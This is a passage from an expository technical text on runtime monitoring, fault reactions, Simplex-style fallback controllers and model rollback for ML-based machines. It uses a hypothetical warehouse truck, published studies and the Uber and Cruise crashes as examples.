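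The allocation therefore changes with the equipment. Without the pressure sensor, a model-level detector would have to catch the same pane of glass, or it would go undetected. The catalog requires developers to coordinate the two lists of faults so that at least one level covers every relevant harmful input area. The lists must also include inputs far outside the application domain that could still occur, and developers have to justify any area for which they consider detection unnecessary. If a model-level detector proves infeasible or too weak, they can pass the problem to functional safety.

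The catalog's headings don't follow the rule strictly. The example of the pedestrian at 35 km/h appears under robustness, which is part of reliability, although comparing a number with a speed limit takes no machine learning. A similar test, which compares an object detector's output with its output for earlier video frames, appears under functional safety. Time limits come under integrity and availability, a risk area concerned with IT security. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, developers can also use AI to build a monitor outside the model, but they then have to consider how independent it is of the model it supervises. For a particular machine, a list of faults is a better guide than the headings.

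### Allocating faults on the truck

If the maker of the hypothetical truck installs the conventional checks and one model-level detector, which measures how far an input is from the training data, the truck still has no second sensor for its surroundings.

| Fault | Model-level detector | System-level monitor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sends a frozen image | None | Sensor diagnosis | Single |
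| Network's result arrives late | None | Time limit | Single |
| Network outputs 400 people | Possible alarm | Limit on detections | Single, perhaps double |
| Dust builds up on the lens | Alarm once features change | Sharpness measurement | Double |
| Truck drives out into the yard | Probable alarm | Position check | Double |
| Network misses the reflective suit in every image | Possible alarm | None | Single and uncertain |
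| Network misses a person in ordinary workwear | Unlikely alarm | None | Gap |
| Glass door blocks the aisle | Unlikely alarm | None | Gap |

The conventional checks cover the technical faults well. The two gaps and the uncertain row are the most dangerous entries because they all concern objects in the truck's path. A better detector for unfamiliar images would help with the suit but not with the workwear, because a person in ordinary workwear looks much like the training data. A laser scanner would help with both, since it registers an obstacle whatever the person is wearing. But its light largely passes through clean glass, so the glass door needs another sensor, such as an ultrasonic one. Judging the truck's protection by the number of monitors could therefore be misleading, because the truck lacks a different kind of measurement.

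Double coverage also increases false alarms. If two monitors each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of images, independently of each other, the truck gets a false alarm on almost 2 percent. For the dusty lens, the maker must also decide what happens when the sharpness measurement is still within its limit but the model-level detector raises an alarm. Both use the same camera image, so their protection is only partly independent. The position check doesn't use the image and would work even with a covered lens.

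### The division in aircraft landing

The April 2026 study by Dario and colleagues tested a similar division on the runway detector described in the previous section. They argue that safety engineers, who check written rules about the state of a machine and its environment, and machine-learning researchers, who look for statistical anomalies in data and networks, have developed monitors largely in isolation from each other. The study's framework sorts monitors by the threat they address: operation outside the permitted conditions, permitted inputs that are unlike the training data, and familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

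Dario and colleagues defined the permitted conditions as a cone-shaped region of approach to the runway. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, descending at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to the side, with further limits on its roll, pitch and yaw. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images met these conditions, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained a small YOLOv5 network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. Splitting the images by runway prevented nearly identical ones from ending up in both sets.

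The test images showed 79 further runways. A detection counted as correct only if the network's rectangle and the true one overlapped by at least 70 percent of their combined area. The monitors worked in series, with the checks of position and image properties before the network and the check of internal features after it.

All three together halved the share of images with an undetected error, to 10.5 percent, but they also rejected 39 percent of everything the network got right. Much of the apparent gain comes from accepting fewer images. The published shares imply the following error rates among the images that remain:

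| Monitors in use | Images accepted | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% |
| Position and internal features | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Adding the image-property monitor to the other two meant rejecting another 13 percent of the images without making the accepted outputs any more trustworthy. But the noise tests showed that the monitor is useful when images are damaged.

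The results support the catalog's assumption that neither level can replace the other. Dario and colleagues altered the test images with noise, blur, fog and excess brightness but left the recorded positions unchanged, so the position check could not detect any of this damage. Conversely, a network may well find the runway from a position outside the cone, where a model-level detector would have nothing to flag. The position check follows written rules that engineers can verify and certify, so it fits easily into functional safety.

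Some monitors are hard to assign to either the model or the surrounding system. The image-property monitor can measure brightness without machine learning, which would place it in functional safety, but its limits come from the training data. Dario and colleagues group tests of consistency over time with monitors of the model because these tests use its output, whereas the catalog includes them among the methods of the surrounding system.

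Which monitor handles fog depends on the available sensors. The written operating conditions required clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset had no weather information, so the operating-condition monitor checked only the cone and the image-property monitor had to handle fog. In the thickest fog, the image-property monitor caught 96 percent of the errors, but only by rejecting about 95 percent of all images, including most of those on which the network was right. An aircraft with a visibility sensor could assign this fault to the operating-condition monitor. Designers can't permanently fix the division between model and system, because each new sensor can move a fault from one to the other.

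The experiment makes monitoring easier than it would be in flight because the position check used the exact positions stored with the synthetic images, while a real aircraft would have to rely on measurements that contain errors. It makes monitoring harder in another respect, because it treats every image separately and so does not use the repeated views of the runway that an aircraft gets during an approach.

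### Monitoring across many missions

Some problems arise without any single image crossing a threshold. For example, the network might become slightly less certain about everyone after a change of workwear supplier. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic and then used on people wearing masks. *Drift tests* compare recent data with older data to look for such changes.

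The catalog names ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, as one possible test. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, developed it so that users don't have to guess how quickly conditions will change. The test keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1 and tries different ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. It reports a change when the averages of the two parts differ by more than

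ε = √((1 / 2m) · ln(4n / δ)), with m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and n = n₀ + n₁

and then discards the older part. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but slower detection. While conditions are stable, the window grows and the test becomes more sensitive. After a change it shrinks, so old data don't distort the new average.

The truck operator could record a 1 for each mission with an emergency stop and a 0 for every other mission. Suppose 2 percent of missions had such a stop over ten days (50,000 missions), and the share then rises to 5 percent. With δ = 0.01, ADWIN needs about 11,700 more missions to detect the change, or a little over two days. It would detect a jump to 20 percent after about 260 missions. The mathematical guarantee assumes independent values, which is another reason to record one value per mission instead of one per image.

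False alarms are a problem here as well. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five drift detectors on census data over simulated periods of 30 days. One of them, the population stability index, sorts the values of a feature into ranges and compares the share aᵢ of new values in each range with the reference share rᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

With no drift and the usual threshold of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day supplied 50 records. It did so on 29 days with 100 records per day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. These false alarms came from chance variation. If 50 records fall into ten equally likely ranges, the expected count is five per range, but some ranges will receive two and others nine. By a standard approximation, this unevenness alone produces an average index of about 0.18.

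A drift test can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than half a day of false alarms per 30 days and raised an alarm on up to 90 percent of the days with strong drift. Maximum mean discrepancy had an equally low false-alarm rate but detected almost no drift under any condition. Singh also concludes that a stricter threshold, corrected for the number of features, greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without the correction.

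Even a correct drift alarm may not indicate a problem. Naveed and colleagues note that the shifts found by tests on input data don't always affect a model's performance. For example, new lamps in the warehouse could change every image without causing an error. Tests on the error rate avoid this weakness, but they require someone to label data, which tests on input data do not.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the labelling effort by having an auxiliary model label most of the data. A small set of true labels corrects that model's bias. Suppose the auxiliary labels imply that the truck's network errs on 3 percent of 10,000 images. People check 200 more images and find that the network errs on 4 percent, while the auxiliary labels imply 2.5 percent for the same 200. The corrected estimate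 is 3 + (4 − 2.5) = 4.5 percent.

Their monitor raises an alarm only if

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where Lₜ is a lower bound on the average error since deployment, U₀ is an upper bound on the error before deployment, and ε is the deterioration that the operator tolerates. The bounds allow for chance, so that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however long the monitor runs. A daily test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. The price is a slow response to late changes. If the network errs on 2 percent of images for 100 days and then on 10 percent, the average since deployment doesn't exceed 3 percent until the fifteenth bad day, even with perfect labels.

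An alarm about one image concerns one truck at one moment, and that truck can brake. A drift alarm means that recent missions differ from earlier ones, and no single image may be the cause. The fleet operator needs to investigate, and the problem may affect all 50 trucks because they run the same model. A drift alarm can still be useful if it takes days, but it comes too late for anyone hurt in the meantime. A drift test also cannot replace the fast detector. The contractor appears in 60 images, while the fleet processes 3.6 million an hour, so her suit has almost no effect on the average.

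Automatic tests need to be supplemented by *periodic re-testing* with fresh, labelled data. Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to match the interval to the expected speed of change. For an application that detects road users, they suggest a yearly check might be enough to show whether it recognises new kinds, such as people on e-scooters. The warehouse operator could re-test with photographs of staff in each new set of workwear before handing it out, which would reveal the problem before the first mission.

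Evidence about rare errors accumulates slowly in ordinary operation. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network misses fewer than one person in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. At 100 encounters a day, that takes 300 days, and the model and the warehouse must stay largely the same throughout. Even a large fleet therefore needs targeted tests with difficult cases.

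Re-testing must include the machine as well as the model. Poretschkin and colleagues mention that replacement actuators with different tolerances can make the old thresholds for a reaction unsuitable. If a workshop fits brakes that decelerate the truck at 1.5 instead of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows from 1.5 to about 1.8 metres. Drift tests on the images and the network's error rate would not raise an alarm, because neither has changed, but a warning that was just early enough with the old brakes would come too late.

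## From alarm to reaction: keep working or go to a safe state

An alarm slows the truck down only if the surrounding system acts on it. That system has to confirm the alarm, judge the situation, choose a reaction, carry it out, check the result and eventually return to normal.

Suppose the detector for unfamiliar images raises an alarm while the truck is travelling at 2 metres per second. Because most single alarms are false, the control software waits to see whether the next images also trigger the detector. It then compares the truck's speed with the last reliable distances to people. If those distances left plenty of room, slowing down may be enough; otherwise the truck brakes. If wheel sensors show that the truck isn't losing speed, the software applies a second brake. The truck speeds up again only when the cause of the alarm has gone.

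The same fault can require different reactions in different places. *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025) gives the example of a car that accelerates by itself. Carmakers grade such hazards from A to D, with D the most serious, according to how often the situation occurs, how well the driver can control it and how badly people could be hurt. The fault rates C when the car is stopping at a pedestrian crossing and B on a motorway, where the driver can control it more easily. Engineers normally make this assessment once, during design. Trapp proposes repeating it while the car drives, using live data about its surroundings. The truck could then react more strongly beside the canteen door than in an empty hall, but its position and map data would become safety-critical too.

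### The time budget

The earlier examples allow a quarter of a second between alarm and braking, which leaves no time to confirm anything. A more cautious time budget starts when a person becomes visible 6 metres ahead and allows half a second for detection, enough for ten images.

| Phase | Duration | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and confirmation | 0.5 s | 1.0 m |
| Decision | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |
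| Brake build-up | 0.3 s | 0.6 m |
| Braking at 2 m/s² | 1.0 s | 1.0 m |
| Total | 2.0 s | 3.0 m |

With speed v, total delay t before the brakes take hold, and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

s = v·t + v² / (2a) = 2 · 1 + 2² / (2 · 2) = 3 m

Setting s to the visible distance d = 6 m and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the truck can still stop in time:

v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t) = 2 · (√7 − 1) ≈ 3.3 m/s

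At 2 metres per second, the truck therefore has 3 metres to spare if the person stands still. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers those 3 metres in the two seconds it takes to stop, leaving no margin. If people may approach, the top speed is 2 metres per second, not 3.3.

The truck can gain time by slowing down before it has confirmed the alarm. Trapp suggests a safety monitor that outputs an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A separate planner, which is not safety-critical, uses this value to adapt early so that the monitor rarely has to intervene. A false alarm then slows the truck a little instead of bringing it to a full stop.

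### Fault tolerance or a safe state

Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish two aims for a reaction, *fault tolerance* and a safe state. Fault tolerance keeps at least basic functions running, and it suits an isolated or brief failure with a manageable risk. For example, if a vehicle's environment recognition briefly drops out, the system can use its most recent description of the surroundings. A safe state is necessary when one failure would cause others, or when the whole function would be lost and nobody could control the risk.

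The safe state depends on the machine. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch off, and a system with a user can hand over control. A moving driverless vehicle may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. In extreme cases, Poretschkin and colleagues allow a system to destroy itself if this minimises the damage.

Their example of a choice between the two aims is a car whose object detector becomes too uncertain to locate an object reliably. The car may temporarily ignore the uncertain detections if the last known distance to the object is large enough for its speed. Otherwise it should, for instance, brake immediately.

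For a stationary object, the permissible bridging time τ follows from the last known distance d₀ and the stopping distance s:

τ = (d₀ − s) / v

At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs 19 metres to stop. If it last detected the object 40 metres away, it can keep driving for about 1.5 seconds before it must react. At 25 metres it has 0.4 seconds, and at 15 metres it cannot stop in time even if it reacts immediately.

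The truck has less time because people move. Suppose its last reliable detection showed a person 6 metres away. Once bridging ends, the truck needs half a second for the decision and brake build-up, and another second to stop. It travels 2 metres in that time, and a person walking towards it covers 2.25 metres. Bridging must therefore end while they are still 4.25 metres apart. The gap closes at 3.5 metres per second, so the truck can bridge for half a second, or ten images.

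This calculation assumes that the last detection was correct. The network never detected the contractor in her reflective suit, so the truck had no last known distance to her. The network's recent output showing a free aisle was as wrong as its current one.

### Pairing each detector with a reaction

Poretschkin and colleagues require a table that assigns a reaction to every detection mechanism, whether it works at model level or in the surrounding system. The table also states whether the reaction aims at fault tolerance or a safe state. The truck maker's table might look like this, with a column added for escalation:

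| Detection | First reaction | Aim | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's result arrives late | Use the last result | Fault tolerance | Stop after 0.5 s |
| Image is unfamiliar | Slow to 1 m/s | Fault tolerance | Stop if the alarm lasts 1 s |
| Lens gathers dust | Slow to 1 m/s, notify the workshop | Fault tolerance | Stop below a second sharpness limit |
| Camera image freezes | Stop | Safe state | None |
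| Truck leaves the permitted halls | Stop | Safe state | None |

Slowing to 1 metre per second is useful because it cuts the stopping distance from 3 metres to 1.25 metres. For the frozen camera, an immediate stop makes more sense because it is unlikely to recover within half a second.

Under the catalog, a fault-tolerant reaction must meet three conditions. A single error must not lead to a loss of safety. The system should report each error to the user and, where feasible, ideally also to the developer or operator. Basic functions should continue until someone or something corrects the error. If that is impossible and safe operation can't continue, the system must move to a safe state. The accident with the contractor showed that the truck fails the first condition.

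Developers must define when the escalation happens. A time limit alone can miss repeated delays. If the network's results arrive late for 0.4 seconds, then once on time, then late for another 0.4 seconds, a timer that restarts with every punctual result never reaches the half-second limit. If this pattern continues, the truck could drive for a whole shift on mostly outdated information. The software should therefore also count late results over a longer period and, for example, stop the truck if more than ten of the last 100 were late.

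Developers must describe the safe state, how quickly and reliably the system reaches it, and how much damage they consider justifiable on the way. Poretschkin and colleagues also require tests that deliberately trigger the detectors, including cases where the system must stop tolerating a fault and go to a safe state. The truck maker could smear grease on the lens in stages and check that the truck first slows and then stops.

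### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Some machines can switch to a simpler controller and keep working. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this approach in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Sha's *Simplex architecture* as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

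Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. A fast program is too complex to verify, while a slow one, Bubble Sort, has a proof of correctness. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A checker then tests whether the list is in order, which takes far less work than sorting it. If the fast program finishes late or with a wrong result, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, even if the fast program is full of errors.

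A control system often can't check whether a command is correct in this way. Sha therefore asks instead whether the simple controller could still stabilise the machine after the command. The states from which it can do so form the *recoverable region*. A *switching logic* predicts the state that would follow the complex controller's next command. It accepts the command if that state lies inside the region and otherwise hands control to the simple controller.

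On the truck, the simple controller would only brake. The truck needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, allowing half a second for the decision and brake build-up. Suppose a distance sensor measures an obstacle 2.05 metres ahead, and the complex controller's next command is to keep going. Fifty milliseconds later, the obstacle would be 1.95 metres away, so the switching logic rejects the command and brakes immediately. If the logic tested only the current distance, it would accept the command and brake 5 centimetres too late.

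This works because the distance comes from a separate sensor. If the distance came from the network that overlooked the contractor, the switching logic would treat the aisle as clear and accept every command. Simplex protects a machine against bad commands but not against wrong information about its surroundings, which caused her accident. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs in time.

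Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of service. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the states in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

### Finding the switching condition

Engineers now use *runtime assurance* as a general term for architectures that monitor an unverified controller and intervene when necessary. Much of the research concerns estimating the size of the recoverable region. If the estimate is too large, the system switches to the simple controller too late, while an estimate that is too small makes it switch when there is no danger, so the complex controller becomes almost useless.

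*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, derives the recoverable region from a mathematical proof. A *barrier certificate* is a function of the machine's state that is, for instance, positive in all dangerous states. Engineers prove that under the simple controller the function can't rise from a negative to a positive value, so every state with a negative value belongs to the recoverable region. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a method for designing the backup controllers themselves so that they cover the largest possible safe region and recover in time.

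*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces unnecessary switching by taking the route into account. The mobile robot in the study has to stay within 1 metre of its planned path, as it might when delivering parcels on a pavement. Whether a backup controller can bring it back depends on how sharply the path bends. Before operation, Jäger and colleagues calculate a separate recoverable region for each range of curvature. While driving, the robot uses only the regions for the bends just ahead, so a sharp bend elsewhere on the route doesn't restrict it on a straight section.

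The robot also has several backup controllers that differ in speed and other settings. The switching logic accepts a command if at least one of them could recover from the result. In simulations and on the real robot, the architecture kept the robot within its safety limit when Jäger and colleagues injected faults, and it also protected a robot controlled by a learned model. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which would fit easily within the truck's 50 milliseconds between images.

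### Preventing rapid switching

A machine at the edge of the recoverable region can switch back and forth many times a second. This *chattering* makes the motion jerky and wears out motors and brakes. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which sets a stricter condition for returning to normal than for leaving it. The truck might slow down when the score for unfamiliar images exceeds 10 but speed up only when it falls below 8. A minimum *dwell time*, such as two seconds in slow mode, also reduces the switching.

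Jäger and colleagues use a measure V(x) that grows with the square of the robot's deviation from its path. The complex controller regains control only if

V(x) ≤ α · c, with 0 < α < 1

where c marks the edge of a central region in which the backup controller reliably stabilises the robot. With α = 0.64, the deviation would have to fall to 80 percent of the value at the edge. They argue that fixed dwell times are unnecessary once the robot is this close to its path. During recovery, a backup controller can hand over only to one with a shorter maximum recovery time. As the list of backups is finite, these switches must end.

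Other architectures adjust or mix commands instead of switching completely. A *safety filter* changes each unsafe command as little as possible, but Jäger and colleagues note that it can also chatter near the limit. *Blending* gradually mixes the commands of both controllers, which makes the movement smoother, but the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average leads straight into it.

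### Switching and limiting in TR 5469

Clause 10.2 of the technical report TR 5469 covers switching to a back-up and limiting the AI's actions. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the back-up can be another controller designed without AI or a power cut. A monitor triggers the switch when it detects abnormal inputs, outputs or internal values. For a moving machine, the decision to switch must also ensure that the back-up can still reach a safe state, because inertia may carry the machine into danger after the switch.

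A supervisor that limits the truck's speed has the same problem. If the truck is still travelling at 2 metres per second with an obstacle 1.2 metres ahead, reducing the permitted speed to zero comes too late. TR 5469 recommends barrier functions for setting the limits early enough. They define a set of states that the machine can't leave even under a limited worst-case command. These sets are usually conservative, because staying inside one doesn't move the machine towards safer states. TR 5469 therefore suggests using the barrier as a detector that activates a conventional stabilising controller.

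### Good detection with a weak reaction

A switching condition covers only the dangers that its designers included. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, show this with simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach a goal on a limited fuel budget. The researchers injected faulty commands into the route planning. Such a command could make a car skip a checkpoint without any risk of a collision. They ran 108 simulated drives for each of six methods, four of which appear here:

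| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex for driving hazards | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Check of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Tsai and Hariri's predictive monitor | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

Simplex detected none of the mission faults because its switching condition covered only local hazards such as collisions. This is a limit of that particular condition, and designers could add restricted zones to it. The check of the current state detected 41 percent of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks per drive, but the cars completed no more missions than they did without a monitor. By the time the check raised an alarm, a car had often lost too much time or fuel to recover.

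The predictive monitor simulates several steps ahead and rejects a command if any of them would be unsafe or make the mission impossible. In a separate comparison, looking one step ahead detected 97 percent of the faults, but the alarms came late and only 52 percent of missions succeeded. Looking four steps ahead detected 86 percent of the faults and raised mission success to 72 percent.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 failed drives with their monitor. In all of them, the fallback had started but was not enough, since it only kept the car in its lane and reduced its speed. Twenty-one of the failures took place in dense traffic, and in 24 the car itself also violated the limits for safe driving. Only nine involved a late or missing detection, so better detectors alone would not have prevented most of the failures.

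How often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily is less certain. In drives without faults, it wrongly rejected 8 percent of feasible commands when looking four steps ahead and 2 percent when looking eight steps ahead. But the success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the test may include as few as six drives per setting.

### Five things to specify for every alarm

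*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of machines that combine learned models with physical action, lists five things that developers should specify for every condition they monitor. For dust on the truck's lens, they could be:

- **Assumption:** The camera image is sharp enough to show a person 6 metres away.
- **Signal:** The software measures sharpness 20 times a second.
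- **Threshold:** Sharpness stays below 70 percent of the value for a clean lens in ten successive images.
- **Response and deadline:** The truck slows to 1 metre per second within two seconds.
- **Responsible authority:** The shift supervisor confirms the alarm and releases the truck after cleaning.

Writing down the assumption helps when conditions change. If the operator later raises the speed to 4 metres per second, the truck will need 8 metres to stop, and anyone who checks the assumption can see that the threshold for 6 metres no longer suffices. The survey adds that developers must specify what happens when a monitor itself fails. If the sharpness measurement stops, the truck shouldn't treat the missing alarm as proof of a clean lens.

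### A late reaction and a wrong one

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with an operator in the driver's seat, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

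The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation. It then delayed braking for one second. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers added this "action suppression" to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. The system also alerted the operator to take over, but she began to brake only after the collision.

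The delay used up five sixths of the remaining time. With a typical deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, one more second of full braking would have reduced the impact speed by at least 25 km/h. Confirming an alarm is reasonable in principle, but it has to fit into the time budget. On the truck at 2 metres per second, the same delay would lengthen the stopping distance from 3 to 5 metres, which would be tolerable. At 3 metres per second, the truck would travel 6 metres before the brakes took hold and hit a stationary person at full speed.

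Handing control to the operator was no substitute for braking. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that people react too slowly to many sudden physical hazards and need information, training and time to take over effectively. An alert about a second before a collision leaves them hardly any time to act.

A driverless car operated by Cruise reacted in time to its own alarm but made the wrong manoeuvre. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in its November 2023 recall report that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision.

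Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another accident, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. The software's assessment of the situation was wrong. It needed to locate the pedestrian before moving the car again, and if it couldn't, staying still was the safer choice.

### When stopping is dangerous

For other machines, stopping can be more dangerous than continuing to move. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions robots that are balancing, supporting a person or holding something hot or fragile. A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power, so it might have to respond to an alarm by taking a controlled step back, putting down its load or holding a stable position until someone can help. An aircraft on its landing approach can't stop, but it can break off the approach and climb if the system reacts while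 the aircraft still has enough height.

Such machines need some of their functions to keep working after the fault. A robot that has to put down a patient still needs working joints, force sensors and enough battery power. The survey therefore recommends that a robot accept a task only if it has enough resources for both the task and a safe recovery. For example, a robot shouldn't start carrying a patient across the room if it has enough energy for the trip but not enough to put the patient down halfway.

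Even for the truck, braking as hard as possible isn't always safest. A high stack of boxes could slide off and hit someone, so the maker may have to limit the deceleration and accept a longer stopping distance. Where a reaction can itself cause damage, Poretschkin and colleagues require developers to show that they considered alternatives and chose the one that minimises the damage.

### Returning to normal

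A stopped truck also has to start again eventually. For applications in the highest protection grade, Poretschkin and colleagues require a stop function that overrides all others and stays active until someone resets it by explicit confirmation. If the Cruise car had made this kind of stop after any contact with a person, it would have stayed where it was.

Having a person reset the truck after every brief slowdown would be impractical, so the truck maker could let it recover from minor faults by itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts and resuming work only after the cause has gone and an authorized person or system has approved the restart. For example, if the truck stops three times in the same aisle, a supervisor should check the aisle before the truck tries again.

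Inspecting the aisle helps if a plastic sheet is hanging from a rack, but not if the network has a weakness. After a reset, this truck and the other 49 with the same model would still fail to detect a person in a reflective suit, as happened with the contractor. The operator can keep the trucks out of shared aisles while the developers work on a correction. If an earlier model version recognised such suits, the operator can instead roll the whole fleet back to it, which is a slower reaction.

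## How a system returns to an earlier model version

Suppose the trucks were running version 7 of the network when one of them hit the contractor in the reflective suit. Version 6 had often misclassified pallets wrapped in shiny film as people, which made the trucks stop needlessly, so the developers retrained it with many pictures of such pallets. The needless stops ended, and version 7 was installed on all 50 trucks. But the retrained network also classified shiny shapes in general as harmless. With version 6, the truck would probably have stopped for the contractor, and the operator now wants to return to that version.

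### Stop first, then change the version

A roll-back is too slow to prevent an accident that is already under way. Under the cautious time budget, a truck has stopped two seconds after a person comes into view. If all 50 trucks download a 200-megabyte package over a shared link of 100 megabits per second, the transfer alone takes more than 13 minutes. Loading a copy stored on the truck is faster, but if it takes half a second, the truck travels a metre in that time without detecting anyone.

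An alarm also rarely shows that the model version is at fault. If the lens is dusty, version 6 will receive the same blurred images as version 7. Finding the cause can take days. If trucks encounter people 100 times a day, running them during a two-day investigation means 200 more encounters while they rely on a suspect network. The trucks should therefore stop, or at least stay out of shared aisles, before anyone decides whether to return to the earlier version.

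*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the software update regulation of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires that a road vehicle cannot be driven during an update that may be unsafe to install while driving. The driver must also be unable to use any function that would affect safety or disturb the installation.

### From saved evidence to release

Before anyone replaces the model, the truck has to save the evidence, including its speed, the 600 camera images from the last half-minute, the network's outputs, the detector's scores and the version of every piece of software. Poretschkin and colleagues require developers to log accidents, analyse their causes, and store and version the model's parameters. Saving the parameters is especially urgent when a model keeps learning on the machine, because the weights that caused the accident may exist only on that truck, and nobody can reproduce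 the error once a technician overwrites them.

The developers then select a version to restore. The most recent predecessor isn't always the right one. If a network learns every night and bad data got in three nights ago, the two versions before the current one have the same problem. Running the saved images through every stored version helps narrow the choice. If version 6 detects the contractor in 57 of the 60 images and version 5 in only 12, version 6 is the better candidate.

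The next step is to compare the old version with the machine as it is now. Since version 6 was last in use, the workshop may have fitted a camera with a different resolution, or weaker brakes. The software may have changed too. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a new release of a software framework can make existing code unreadable. This is a particular risk for an archived model, because nobody may have tried to load it for months.

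The switch should never leave the truck with only part of a version. A common method uses two storage areas. The truck writes version 6 into the free area, compares its checksum with the recorded one, and only then changes the setting for which area it loads at start-up. If the battery dies partway through, version 7 is still complete. The truck must then stay locked, because otherwise it would restart with the faulty network.

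To verify the roll-back, the truck processes a fixed set of test images, and its software compares the outputs with those recorded when version 6 was new. A technician can then place a dummy in a reflective suit in the aisle and check that the truck stops. This test covers the brakes and the control software as well as the network.

If one truck works properly with the earlier version, the others can switch to it too. A truck that was switched off during the change might start the next morning with version 7, so the fleet server should check the version before it assigns a mission. The developers also need to mark version 7 as withdrawn, or the next automatic update may reinstall it. The report should include what changed and why, and a warning to the warehouse staff that the trucks will again stop for shiny pallets.

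### What belongs to a version

The weights of version 6 work properly only with the other parts that the developers built and tested alongside them. The following table shows what happens if a technician restores the weights but leaves everything else as it was under version 7.

| Part left at version 7 | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Pre-processing | The network receives wrongly scaled images |
| Decision threshold | The truck ignores people whom the network detected |
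| Model-level detector | Ordinary images trigger alarms, strange ones don't |
| Interfaces and software libraries | The model doesn't load, or the control software misreads its outputs |
| Permitted speed | The truck drives faster than the tests of version 6 allow |
| Test evidence | Nobody can show which inputs the running network handles |

If version 6 expects brightness values from 0 to 1 but the system still supplies the 0 to 255 range that version 7 expects, the restored network receives numbers up to 255 times too large. Keeping version 7's threshold can do as much damage. Suppose version 7 counts a shape as a person from a score of 0.8, and version 6 from 0.5. If version 6 gives the contractor a score of 0.6, the truck would stop under version 6's own threshold, but it keeps going because the system still requires 0.8.

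The detector is easy to forget during a rollback because it may be a separate program. For example, a distance check might use a single feature of the network. In version 6, this feature averages 100 on the training images, with a standard deviation of 20. In version 7, it averages 40, with a standard deviation of 5. If the system returns to version 6 but the detector keeps the figures for version 7, an ordinary image with a value of 100 lies (100 − 40) / 5 = 12 standard deviations from the average and triggers an alarm. A strange image with a value of 40 is three standard deviations from the version 6 average, but it scores 0 and passes.

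Storing all these parts as one package under one version number prevents such mixtures. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes such packages for robots. Each contains the executable skill, information for rolling it back, and a description of its inputs and outputs, the other software it needs, its permissions and the environments it may run in. A registry keeps the active version, the candidates and the earlier versions apart, and records where each came from and which tests it passed. The truck maker would have to add the detector, with its figures and threshold, to the package.

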